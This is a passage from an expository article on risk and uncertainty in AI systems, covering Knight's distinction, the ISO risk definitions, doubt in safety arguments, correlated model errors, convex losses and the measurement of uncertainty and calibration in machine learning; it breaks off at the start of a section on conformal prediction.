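# Uncertainty, Risk and Risk Appetite in AI Systems

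## What risk and uncertainty mean

Risk is the possibility of harm, and people usually describe it by how probable the harm is and how severe it would be. Uncertainty is incomplete knowledge of what will happen, how likely it is or how bad it would be. Both ideas are much older than artificial intelligence (AI), and economists, engineers and insurers each have their own vocabulary for them. An organisation that builds or adopts an AI system needs such a vocabulary because it must decide whether to use, restrict or withhold the system while it knows only part of what the system will do.

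A traditional machine learning model learns one task from data and returns a label or a number, such as a credit score. A generative model produces open-ended text, images or code, and people can use it for many tasks. An agent is a generative model that takes a series of actions through tools, such as a web browser, to finish a task.

### Knight's distinction and the subjectivist reply

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the American economist Frank Knight (1921) used "risk" for cases where probabilities are measurable and "uncertainty" for cases where they are not. He drew the distinction to explain why businesses make profits. He reasoned that a business which knew the probability of every outcome could average its losses over many ventures and treat them as a fixed cost, and competition would then leave no profit. Profit therefore had to come from uncertainty, which averaging does not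 remove.

Knight's argument rests on how people arrive at a probability. The chance of rolling a six can be calculated from the symmetry of the die. An insurer can't calculate the chance of a fire that way, but it can count how often similar buildings have burned. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory can use neither method. The manufacturer measures what can be measured and makes an estimate, but there are too few similar past decisions to show how often such estimates are wrong. For Knight, a probability describes a group of instances, and a situation that is "in a high degree unique" belongs to no group whose frequencies anyone knows.

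Knight did not think the line between risk and uncertainty was sharp. Nothing is completely unique, so a person can always group a case with others by accepting a looser idea of similarity. Someone deciding whether to extend a factory could ask what share of all factory extensions succeed, though Knight doubted that anyone would act on the answer. His "risk" also differs from the everyday word, since it requires a known probability but need not involve harm.

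Subjectivists reply that a person can always assign a probability, however unusual the event. *Uncertainty measures* (Cuzzolin, 2021) sets out the precise form that the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti gave this view. A person states a number *p* for an event *A* and must then accept a bet with gain *c*(*p* − 1<sub>*A*</sub>), where 1<sub>*A*</sub> is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. An opponent chooses *c*, which may be positive or negative, so the person cannot know in advance which side of the bet they will hold. The only requirement is coherence, which means that the opponent cannot use the stated numbers to build a set of bets on which the person loses whatever happens. Someone who gives 60% to rain tomorrow and 60% to no rain is incoherent. The opponent can sell them a bet on each outcome for 60p, with each winning bet paying £1, so they spend £1.20 and collect £1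 whether or not it rains. This method does not require a group of similar cases, so it applies to a single factory as well as to a die.

The statistician Leonard Savage reached a similar conclusion by reasoning from people's choices. According to *Risk Awareness in HTN Planning* (Alnazer, Georgievski and Aiello, 2022), his theorem holds that a rational person chooses as if maximising expected utility. Expected utility is the sum of the outcomes' values to that person, each weighted by the probability the person assigns to it.

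Knight had already granted that a person facing a single isolated case turns an opinion into a fraction and then treats it like any other probability, so the distinction between risk and uncertainty makes no difference to conduct. But he rejected the economist Irving Fisher's view that this number is all there is. A manufacturer, he argued, forms an estimate, judges how far to trust it, and acts on both.

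There is still dispute about how much a probability is worth when little evidence supports it. A subjectivist may assign a 2% chance of failure to both a routine operation and an untried machine, and would accept the same odds on a single bet on either. Yet a week of trials could change the estimate for the machine a lot, but would barely change the one for the operation. People seem to be sensitive to this difference. Cuzzolin cites Ellsberg's paradox, the finding that people prefer known odds to unknown ones. One way to show the difference is to state a range. Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, give the example of an evaluator who says that a model has a 25% to 50% chance of producing inaccurate information, rather than a 40% chance. This means the evaluator judges the error to be at least as likely as two heads in two coin flips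 and no more likely than one head in one flip. Wilson and colleagues would also have the evaluator state how strong the knowledge behind the range is. There is a separate debate about which decision rule a person should follow when only a range is available.

### Two standard definitions of risk

Safety standards define risk in terms of harm. *Safety aspects* (2014), usually called Guide 51, is published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). It defines risk as a combination of how likely harm is and how severe it would be, where harm means injury to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. The European Union's AI Act has almost the same definition of risk, as Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati note in *AI-related Risk and Uncertainty*.

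ISO's *Risk management* (2018), the general standard for organisations known as ISO 31000, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". An effect is any deviation from what the organisation expected, welcome or unwelcome, so risk also includes a product selling twice as well as planned. In a companion vocabulary, ISO (2022) defines uncertainty as a deficiency of information and calls it the "root source of risk". A committee is reviewing a draft third edition of ISO 31000, which will replace the 2018 text.

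The two definitions can lead to opposite conclusions about the same situation. Suppose the owners of a plant know for certain that a leak will injure ten workers this year. Under Guide 51, the risk is the highest possible for injuries of that severity, because the probability is 1. Under ISO 31000, read literally, there is hardly any risk, because nobody lacks information and nothing will differ from what the owners expect. Now suppose a company sells an untested food additive that is probably harmless. If the best estimates of the probability and severity of harm are both low, the risk is low under Guide 51, but under ISO 31000 the lack of testing is itself the source of the risk.

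Whether uncertainty rises with risk therefore depends on the definition of risk. Under ISO 31000, the two are linked almost by definition, because ignorance about anything that affects the objectives creates risk, and other ignorance does not count. Under Guide 51, risk and uncertainty are separate quantities, so whether they move together has to be calculated or observed.

Anyone who applies Guide 51 still faces uncertainty, because they have to estimate risk from whatever information they have. ISO/IEC also describe "safe" as protection from "recognized hazards", which leaves out hazards nobody has thought of. Researchers in risk science, a discipline that emerged in the 1980s, try to avoid this gap by defining risk as "uncertainty about and severity of the consequences" of an activity for something people value. In practice, uncertainty often goes unquantified. Wilson and colleagues reviewed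 research on the fairness of hiring tools and found that only one of 21 common metrics could quantify probabilistic uncertainty, and that researchers reported their results with no estimate of variability 75% of the time.

For the most capable general-purpose systems, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) takes the sequence of steps from ISO 31000 but gives priority to Guide 51 for the content, because the main aim there is to protect human life and physical integrity. A definition based on harm also takes strangers into account from the start, whereas a developer could meet all of its own objectives while its product injured them. ISO does tie objectives to the needs of everyone with an interest in the matter, but the organisation writes them.

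### Kinds of uncertainty

Evidence can reduce epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge, but not aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance in the thing being predicted. *The use of multiple models within an organisation* (Dent, Goldstein and colleagues, 2020), a paper on computer models, illustrates both with a coin. Uncertainty about the result of a single toss is aleatoric, and no further experiment or analysis would reduce it. If nobody is sure that the coin is fair, there is also epistemic uncertainty about the probability of heads, which tossing the coin many times would reduce.

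The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on what people can measure. Knight observed that identical dice thrown in the same way would land the same way, so chance would not exist for someone who could measure everything. Nobody can measure a throw that closely, and in practice "aleatoric" means uncertainty that more data of the same kind would not remove.

Deep uncertainty exists when people do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities or even the possible outcomes. Dent and colleagues treat it as a form of epistemic uncertainty. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change also allows for disagreement in its general definition of uncertainty, under which incomplete knowledge may come from missing information or from "disagreement about what is known or even knowable" (reproduced in Disaster Risk Gateway's *Uncertainty*).

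Alnazer and colleagues use a scale of five levels, taken from work on uncertainty in physics, that helps to place these cases:

- Level 1 is complete certainty.
- At level 2 the outcomes and their probabilities are known.
- At level 3 the outcomes are known and statistics can supply the probabilities.
- At level 4 statistics can supply only part of the answer, and the remaining probabilities express belief.
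- Level 5 is ignorance that no amount of data would cure.

They match Knight's "risk" to levels 2 and 3 and his "uncertainty" to level 4.

With AI, uncertainty inside a system also differs from uncertainty about the system. Uncertainty inside a system concerns its own answer. For example, a credit model may put an applicant's chance of default at 50%. For traditional models, a formula based on entropy splits this uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts. Uncertainty about a system belongs to the people around it, who do not fully know what it will do or cause. Either kind can be large while the other is small. A 50% score is the most uncertain a default prediction can be, but a lender may know from long experience that about half of the applicants with that score default, and so have little doubt about the model. Conversely, a generative model may attach 99% confidence to an answer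 while its developer has little idea what a million users will do with such answers.

### Four cases

A fair coin is the simplest case and is at level 2. The probability of heads is 50%, the uncertainty is all aleatoric, and Knight would call a bet on the toss a risk.

Now suppose a coin lands heads either 30% or 70% of the time, with no reason to favour either figure. The probability of heads on a single toss is again 50%, so a subjectivist bets on it exactly as on the fair coin. Over a hundred tosses, however, the fair coin gives about 50 heads, while this one gives about 30 or about 70. A few dozen tosses are usually enough to tell which figure is right. That resolves the epistemic uncertainty, but the outcome of the next toss is still uncertain. The difference between the coins doesn't matter to a person placing one bet, but it does matter to a casino that takes thousands of bets on the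 same coin.

A credit score is a more complicated version of the second coin. Suppose a model gives an applicant a 4% chance of default. The lender has records of many thousands of loans, so it can count what happened in similar cases, as Knight's insurer does. The uncertainty about whether this applicant will lose a job next year is mostly aleatoric, given the data that lenders hold. Epistemic uncertainty is greater if the records contain few borrowers like this one. Knight noted that insurers keep dividing their groups to make the members more alike, and each division leaves fewer cases to count. A recession adds uncertainty about the model itself, because past borrowers may no longer be a guide to new ones. On the whole, the case belongs at level 3, but it moves towards level 4 when conditions change.

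ISO 31000's definition of risk covers both the lender's losses and its unexpected gains on the loan. Guide 51's definition fits the loan less well, because a person whom the model wrongly turns down suffers no injury to health or damage to property in the ordinary sense. Anyone who uses Guide 51's formula for such a system first has to widen its notion of harm.

A newly released general-purpose model is by far the hardest of the four to assess. Under the Guide 51 procedure, an assessor identifies the likely users, then the intended use and foreseeable misuse, then each hazard, before estimating the risk. The early steps take an afternoon for a credit model. But nobody can list every use of a model that writes code, gives advice and operates other software, so the assessor has to estimate the risk with some hazards missing. Ziosi and colleagues point out that most existing AI standards address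 narrow systems, and that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature.

Earlier models offer a loose comparison class, and a developer can learn from what happened after their release. The developer has to judge how far the comparison holds, because the new model may do things that the old ones could not. A subjectivist can still put the chance of a serious accident in the first year at 2%, and that figure may be useful for ranking one danger against another. But it isn't based on thousands of past outcomes, as a lender's estimate of default is. Most of this uncertainty belongs at level 4, and it is deep where experts dispute which outcomes are possible.

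### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

*AI-Related Risk* (Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati, 2024) offers a way to analyse such cases, using a framework from research on natural disasters that divides risk into hazard, exposure and vulnerability. In an earthquake zone, the hazard is the earthquake, with its probability and magnitude. The exposure is the people and buildings within its reach. Their vulnerability depends on things like building standards and evacuation plans. No one can prevent the earthquake, but a government can reduce exposure by limiting building in the zone and reduce vulnerability by strengthening existing buildings.

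In *AI-related Risk and Uncertainty*, Zanotti and colleagues show that AI systems can be dangerous for different reasons. Software that manages road traffic has a high hazard because a failure can kill. A recommender system on a large online platform may do little harm to any one user, but its exposure is enormous. EU law sets the threshold for a very large platform at 45 million monthly users in the EU. Robots in schools and elderly care deal with vulnerable people, so even a modest hazard calls for caution. Zanotti and colleagues go a little far in claiming that a high hazard is enough to make a system high-risk, whatever the exposure and vulnerability. Traffic software that fails on an empty road hurts nobody, and by their own account risk arises from hazard, exposure and vulnerability together.

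The scheme is compatible with Guide 51, whose "probability" already includes exposure to the hazard and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm. The scheme lists these separately, so an organisation can see which ones it can change.

The authors add two kinds of uncertainty to this account of risk. People can quantify the first kind by replacing a single probability with an interval, or by assigning a probability to each candidate probability. The second kind, severe uncertainty, cannot be quantified in a meaningful way, and the authors' main example is general-purpose AI. Because such a system can do tasks nobody designed it for, it is harder to tell what may go wrong, who would be exposed, and how badly they would be harmed. For example, anyone can foresee that some user will get past a model's safeguards and have it write malware, but the authors argue that it is unclear how to assign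 a probability to this before the model is in wide use.

The argument is conceptual and rests on no measurements, and it is stronger for some components than for others. A company that runs a model on its own servers can count its users, so direct exposure is partly known soon after release, but the people those users affect are much harder to count. A subjectivist would also object that anyone willing to bet on the malware case can give it a probability. The word "meaningfully" in the argument implies the same reply Knight gave, that such a probability exists but has too little to support it.

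Dividing risk into components is still useful in practice, because an organisation can act on one component while another remains unknown. A developer that first releases a model to 500 testers caps direct exposure without knowing the probability of any failure. The cap works for harms that stay with the user, such as those from bad medical advice. It does much less against malware, since a single tester could use the model to write a program that spreads to millions of computers.

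## When uncertainty makes risk larger

When risk means the probability and severity of harm, as in Guide 51, more uncertainty often increases risk, but it can also leave risk unchanged or reduce it.

### Doubt about the argument behind an estimate

A very low estimate of risk is only as reliable as the reasoning behind it. In *Probing the Improbable* (2008), Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg imagine a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Strictly, this is the chance of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. The experts who wrote it may have slipped in a calculation, left something out of their model or relied on a mistaken theory. If *X* means that the catastrophe happens and *A* means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

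*P*(*X*) = *P*(*X*|*A*) × *P*(*A*) + *P*(*X*|not *A*) × *P*(not *A*)

Here *P*(*X*|*A*) is the probability of *X* given *A*. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The first term is just under 1 in a billion. The second is 1/1,000 × 1/10,000, or 1 in 10 million. The total is therefore about 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the stated figure. Almost all of it comes from the second term, so refining the experts' original calculation would hardly change the total.

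A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. They also describe a safety analysis for a particle collider in New York, which put the chance of destroying the Earth in one particular way below 2 in a billion per year. The analysis had about 30 steps, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each would make the chance of a flaw about 0.3%. It was in fact flawed, because the physicists had taken the Earth's survival so far as evidence of safety, even though nobody could have observed its destruction. Two other researchers noticed this after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate was below 1 in a trillion, so a flaw in a safety argument does not mean that the danger is real.

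Arguments about AI systems are probably less reliable than arguments in physics. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines a fragment of a safety case which argued that a model could not give attackers much help with cyberattacks. All seven parts of the fragment had to hold, so a reviewer needed about 99.3% confidence in each part to be 95% confident in the whole (0.993<sup>7</sup> ≈ 0.95). Barrett, Fox and colleagues expected that level of confidence to be very hard to reach, especially where a part depended on judgements about the future.

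Even a reviewer who reached 95% confidence in the argument would have to include the 5% chance that it is unsound when calculating the total risk. Suppose the chance of a major attack is 1 in 10,000 if the argument is sound and 1 in 100 if it isn't. The total risk is then about 6 in 10,000, six times the figure in the argument.

Doubt about an argument raises a very low risk estimate because almost any alternative is higher. It lowers very high estimates, as Ord and colleagues point out, and can lower moderate ones too. If someone estimates a 10% chance of disaster from an argument that has a 1 in 5 chance of being wrong, and would otherwise estimate 2%, the combined figure is 8.4%. This matters for AI because, as *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) observes, the probabilities of disaster people propose are "very far from tiny".

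### Is the second probability only a guess?

One objection to the formula is that *P*(*X*|not *A*) is itself a guess. Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what value to give it. In the first example, raising it from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 would raise the total from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 10,000, so anyone who wants an alarming estimate can get one by choosing a high value.

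But leaving the term out is also a guess, because it makes the strong assumption that the term is close to zero. With a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw, the total risk stays close to 1 in a billion only if the chance of catastrophe given a flaw is well below 1 in a million. Anyone who leaves the term out would have to defend that figure without relying on the flawed argument.

The online essay *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* suggests that if an argument fails, a person should go back towards what they would have believed without it. For example, if an election model gives the incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion chance and the model turns out to be broken, a sensible estimate is near even odds. This also means that an argument that deserves 99% trust can cut a probability by a factor of a hundred at most. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*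 (2017), a physicist who had assessed the Large Hadron Collider spoke of probabilities below 10<sup>−40</sup>. No human reasoning is reliable enough to support a number that small.

The fallback also explains why doubt sometimes leaves an estimate unchanged. Bob has a one in a billion chance of winning a lottery with a billion players. He may have misunderstood how the lottery works, or somebody may have rigged it, but there is no more reason to think it was rigged for Bob than for anyone else. Ord and colleagues use similar reasoning to answer the objection that their formula would forbid everything, even dropping a pencil. Nobody knows how dropping a pencil could destroy the world, so not dropping it seems just as likely to do so. The formula matters when there is a plausible way for harm to happen and people are relying on an argument to rule it out.

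Engineers can also avoid the guess by assuming the worst. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) consider an expert who believes, with doubt *x*, that a system's failure probability is below *y*. Bishop and colleagues assume that the system always fails if the doubt is justified, so the chance of failure on the next use is at most *x* + *y* − *xy*. This bound is safe, but it makes low failure probabilities hard to claim. For the report with the one in a billion estimate, the bound is about 1 in 1,000. To claim a failure probability of 1 in 1,000, an expert would need 99.91% confidence that the true figure is below 1 in 10,000.

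A little testing makes the bound more useful. In one example, an expert is 99% confident that a system fails less than once in 2,000 uses. Before any testing, the worst-case chance of failure is about 1 in 95. After 50 uses without a failure, it is about 1 in 1,750, because a system that fails most of the time would have failed by then. This result holds only if the tests resemble real use and someone notices every failure. The method suits software that people can run repeatedly, but it doesn't help much with a catastrophe that could happen only once.

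A second argument for the same conclusion can reduce the doubt too. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. Without evidence of independence, the bounds in *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, show only that the chance is between zero and 1 in 1,000. More evidence from a single source may add very little. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) shows that even a low rate of systemic failure, in which something corrupts all the observations at once, makes very high confidence hard to reach. Past a certain point, more unanimous evidence can lower confidence, because it starts to suggest such a failure.

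### One error rate shared by many uses

Uncertainty can also make large losses more likely without changing the expected number of errors. Suppose an organisation uses a model 10,000 times and knows that the model makes a mistake in 1% of uses. If the mistakes are independent, the organisation should expect 100, with a standard deviation of about 10. The chance of more than 150 mistakes is about one in a million.

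Now suppose the error rate is equally likely to be 0.2% or 1.8%, and nobody knows which. The expected number of errors is still 100, but the actual number will probably be close to 20 or 180. The standard deviation is about 81, and the chance of more than 150 errors is 49%. An organisation that can cope with at most 150 errors now faces a much larger risk.

If *n* is the number of uses and *p* is the error rate, the variance of the number of errors is the average of *np*(1 − *p*) plus *n*<sup>2</sup> times the variance of *p*. The first term comes from chance in each use and is about 98 here. The second comes from not knowing the rate and is 6,400. Because the second term grows with the square of *n*, it matters little in a small trial but makes up most of the variance in a large deployment. Not knowing the rate raises the standard deviation from about 1.0 to 1.3 in 100 uses, and from about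 100 to about 8,000 in a million uses.

Knight's businesses could average their losses over many ventures, but averaging works only if the ventures fail for separate reasons. Suppose the same 10,000 uses were spread over 100 models, each with an independent, equal chance of a 0.2% or a 1.8% error rate. About half the models would have the lower rate, and the standard deviation of total errors would be only about 13. If one model handles all 10,000 uses, they share the same unknown error rate, so averaging over them doesn't reduce the uncertainty about that rate.

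According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than noisier, independent judges would, because the failures coincide. If two banks assess an applicant with the same model, they will usually make the same mistake, so the applicant can't get a second opinion by going to the other bank.

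Buying from different suppliers helps less than one might hope. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company had more errors in common, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies with different designs. These figures don't measure how often two models are both wrong, so they can't be used directly in the variance formula, but they do suggest that different suppliers' models often fail for common reasons.

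Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the employers had ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none. Some of this exclusion may be justified, because employers who judge well will agree about unsuitable applicants even when they judge independently. The 0.3% from random ranking is therefore a fairly low baseline for comparison.

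Shared errors also weaken safeguards. If two filters each miss 5% of harmful requests and fail independently, 0.25% get past both, but if they miss the same requests, 5% do. Using one model to check another has a similar weakness. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they marked wrong answers as correct when they would have given the same answers. Such a check can make an error rate look lower than it is. Yet published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook dependence between events, according to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025).

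The problem matters directly to insurers, because their business relies on claims not all arriving together. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said that insurers could absorb one $400 million loss, but not a thousand or more linked claims, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI related risks from corporate policies*. Covering many regions doesn't protect insurers much either. A flood damages one region, but a report by the reinsurance company Gallagher Re warns that flaws in a widely used model could cause losses across industries and countries at once, according to Bolivar's *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*.

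### Losses that grow faster than errors

Spreading the possible number of errors more widely around the same average raises the expected loss when each further error adds more loss than the last. If every error adds the same loss, the expected loss doesn't change. Loss that grows faster with each error is a convex function *L* of the number of errors *X*, and by Jensen's inequality the average of *L*(*X*) is at least as large as *L* at the average of *X*.

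To see the effect, suppose that one small team has to repair all the errors in the 10,000-use example, and that the work gets slower as the errors pile up. With *n* errors, each costs £*n* to repair, so the total is £*n*<sup>2</sup>. A hundred errors cost £10,000. If there are equally likely to be 20 errors or 180, the cost is either £400 or £32,400, an average of £16,400. Uncertainty about the error rate has added £6,400 to the expected loss without adding a single expected error. (Chance variation in the count adds about another £100 in both cases.)

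The £6,400 follows from a rule of thumb that *Performance in a variable world* (Denny, 2019) gives for how changing temperature affects animals. Under this rule, the average result is roughly the result at the average input, plus half the curve's second derivative times the input's variance. For *n*<sup>2</sup>, the second derivative is 2 and the variance from the unknown rate is 6,400, so the addition is exactly 6,400.

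*Scientific uncertainty and climate change* (Lewandowsky, Risbey and colleagues, 2014) applied the inequality to global warming. It kept the expected warming at 3°C and raised the standard deviation from 0.5°C to 2.5°C. The chance of more than 5°C rose from 0.06% to 14.5%, and the chance of less than 2°C rose from about 1% to 42.5%. Because each extra degree does more damage than the last, the damage added by the hotter outcomes outweighs the damage avoided in the cooler ones. With one damage formula quoted in the paper, expected damage more than doubles.

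Whether losses from AI errors are convex depends on the use. A hundred bad product descriptions probably cost a shop about a hundred times as much as one. Credit may be different. A customer whom one lender wrongly rejects may be able to borrow from another, but not if every lender makes the same mistake. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) warns that shared weaknesses in widely used models could lead many firms to misjudge the same risks, and could leave some households and businesses without services.

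The inequality reverses when losses level off. Suppose a supplier must pay £1,000 for each error, but its contract caps the total at £100,000. If the error rate is known to be 1%, the supplier expects to pay about £96,000. If the rate is equally likely to be 0.2% or 1.8%, the supplier expects to pay about £20,000 or the full £100,000, an average of £60,000. The expected harm is £100,000 either way, so customers bear the difference. The supplier therefore gains from uncertainty about its own product and has less reason to pay for tests that would remove that uncertainty.

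### When uncertainty leaves risk unchanged or lowers it

For a single use with a fixed loss, only the average probability of error matters. If an error would cost £5,000, the expected loss on one use is £50, whether the error rate is known to be 1% or is equally likely to be 0.2% or 1.8%. Bishop and colleagues make the same point about safety systems. The probability that a system fails the next time someone needs it is the mean of an expert's beliefs about its failure rate, however widely those beliefs are spread. This is why the coin that might land heads 30% or 70% of the time was no worse than a fair coin for someone placing one bet.

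Uncertainty can also make a system less likely to breach a limit. Wilson and colleagues illustrate this with a US test for fairness in hiring, under which an outcome is unfair if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the highest group's. More spread makes an unfair outcome more likely if the expected ratio is 85%, but less likely if it is 75%, because the spread puts some of the possible outcomes above 80%. Similarly, over the 10,000 uses, a limit of 50 errors is almost certain to be breached if the error rate is known to be 1%, but has about an even chance of holding if the rate may be 0.2%.

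New evidence may also show that a feared risk is small. Suppose the organisation first runs 299 realistic tests and finds no errors. The calculation in *R-BED* then gives 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%. If the rate can only be 0.2% or 1.8%, the chance that it is 1.8% falls from 50% to under 1%, and the expected number of errors in 10,000 uses falls from 100 to about 21.

But the tests could have gone the other way. Before seeing any results, the organisation can't expect them to lower its estimate, because the estimates it would reach after good and bad results average out to the same 100 errors. Testing lowers the expected harm only if the organisation would act differently after a bad result, for example by not using the model.

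### Four combinations of risk and uncertainty

Uncertainty does not always raise risk, so a system can combine high or low uncertainty with high or low risk. Wilson and colleagues ask for a statement of strength of knowledge, which helps a decision-maker tell these cases apart.

If a hospital tests a model on 50,000 scans of known tumours and finds that it misses one in ten, letting the model work alone carries a high risk with little uncertainty. More research on the model would barely change the estimate, so the hospital would do better to spend the money on a second reader for the scans. Many medicines are similar. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of drugs that strain the liver. Doctors know what liver damage looks like and how it affects patients, so the main task is to find out how often a given dose causes it.

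An email filter might wrongly hide one message in 10,000, a rate measured over many millions of messages. If people can still find the hidden messages, both the risk and the uncertainty are low.

A new general-purpose model that can operate other software across thousands of companies may be high in both uncertainty and risk. Carpenter and colleagues argue that many potential harms from the most advanced AI have neither happened nor "been meaningfully imagined". Touzet and colleagues attribute much of the uncertainty to how developers make these systems. Developers fit billions of internal values to data instead of designing each part, so they have no blueprint for predicting what a system will do. The risk is called high because of how severe the harm could be and how many people are exposed, but this is a judgement, and better evidence could lower it. Carpenter and colleagues expect that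 working through detailed scenarios would sometimes reduce excessive pessimism.

Risk can be low despite high uncertainty when something other than knowledge of the model limits the harm. A charity might use the same new model to suggest headlines for its newsletter. Nobody knows how often the suggestions will be bad, but an editor reads each one and the worst likely result is a wasted minute. The low risk estimate depends on the editor's review and on the model having no access to anything else. If the charity later lets the model send the newsletter, the risk will need to be estimated again, even though the model is the same.

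## Uncertainty in traditional machine learning

The examples so far assumed an error rate, which people can often measure for a traditional model. A credit-scoring model predicts whether a borrower will repay or default, so it has only two possible answers, and the lender eventually learns which was right. Generative models rarely meet these conditions, so they need other methods.

### Splitting the uncertainty in one prediction

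Entropy measures how uncertain a prediction is. If a model gives an applicant a probability *p* of default, the entropy in bits is

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log<sub>2</sub> *p* − (1 − *p*) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*)

The entropy of a prediction with two possible outcomes is zero when the model gives one outcome a probability of 100%, and it reaches its maximum of one bit at 50%. A 4% chance of default has an entropy of 0.24 bits.

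One prediction doesn't reveal how much of its entropy comes from a lack of data. To find out, a lender can train an ensemble, which is a group of models for the same task, and see how far their predictions differ. With neural networks, the usual approach is to train one design several times from different random starting values. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, treat these "deep ensembles" as the gold standard. The entropy of the ensemble's average prediction has two parts:

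*H*(*y* | *x*, *D*) = E<sub>*w*</sub>[*H*(*y* | *x*, *w*)] + *I*(*y*; *w* | *x*, *D*)

Here *y* is the outcome, *x* is the applicant's details, *D* is the training data and *w* is the parameters, or learned values, of one model. The first term, the average entropy of the individual models' predictions, measures aleatoric uncertainty. *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains that fixing one model removes the doubt about which model is right, leaving only the chance in the outcome. The second term, the mutual information between the outcome and the parameters, measures epistemic uncertainty. It is the average amount by which learning the right parameters would reduce the entropy.

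Suppose a lender has two models and two applicants. Both applicants have an average predicted default probability of 0.5.

| Predictions of the two models | Total entropy | Aleatoric part | Epistemic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |

The first applicant probably resembles very few past borrowers, and the models have extrapolated differently. The second may resemble thousands, half of whom defaulted. More loan records would help with the first applicant but not with the second.

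Some researchers doubt that these are the right measures, and *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) raises the question in its subtitle. An ensemble whose predictions are spread evenly over every probability from 0 to 1 seems to represent complete ignorance, yet its epistemic part is only 0.28 bits, about half that of the two models that disagree. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues, 2026) describes an alternative based on variance. It splits a total of 0.25 into 0.09 aleatoric and 0.16 epistemic for the first applicant, and makes all of it aleatoric for the second. The same oddity remains, though, because the evenly spread ensemble still has a lower epistemic part (0.08) than the two models.

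### Calibration

A credit model is calibrated if about 4% of the borrowers it gives a 4% chance of default actually default. A lender can only check this over groups, because a single loan either defaults or doesn't. The lender sorts past loans into bins by predicted probability and compares the average prediction in each bin with the share that defaulted. Plotting these two values against each other gives a reliability diagram, where a calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal.

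The expected calibration error (ECE) averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the loans:

ECE = Σ<sub>*m*</sub> (*n*<sub>*m*</sub>/*n*) × |*d*<sub>*m*</sub> − *p*<sub>*m*</sub>|

Bin *m* holds *n*<sub>*m*</sub> of the *n* loans, with an average prediction of *p*<sub>*m*</sub> and a default rate of *d*<sub>*m*</sub>. Suppose 10,000 loans fall into three bins:

| Loans | Average prediction | Default rate | Gap |
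|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 5% | 6% | 1 point |
| 3,000 | 15% | 20% | 5 points |
| 1,000 | 40% | 50% | 10 points |

The ECE is 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.031. The largest gap, 0.10, is the maximum calibration error, which matters more when poor calibration in one group could do serious damage.

A model that gave every applicant the average default rate would be calibrated, with an ECE of zero, but a lender couldn't use it to identify who is more likely to default. Lenders therefore also measure how well a model ranks borrowers by risk, often with AUROC. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted had a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen one who repaid. Random guessing gives 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

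Accuracy and calibration can also move in opposite directions. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) found that the image classifiers of the time were more accurate than older ones but much too confident. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, further training can still lower its loss by pushing its probabilities closer to 100%. A common correction, Platt scaling, leaves the model unchanged and replaces its raw score *z* with the probability σ(*az* + *b*), where σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. An analyst chooses *a* and *b* to fit data not used to train the model. The paper found that temperature scaling, a version with a single adjustable number, worked well on most of the datasets tested. These corrections assume that future cases will resemble the data used to fit them.

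### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction produces a set of answers that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, set out the most common version, which a lender could use as follows:

1. The lender sets aside some loans with known outcomes, say 999, that played no part in training the model.
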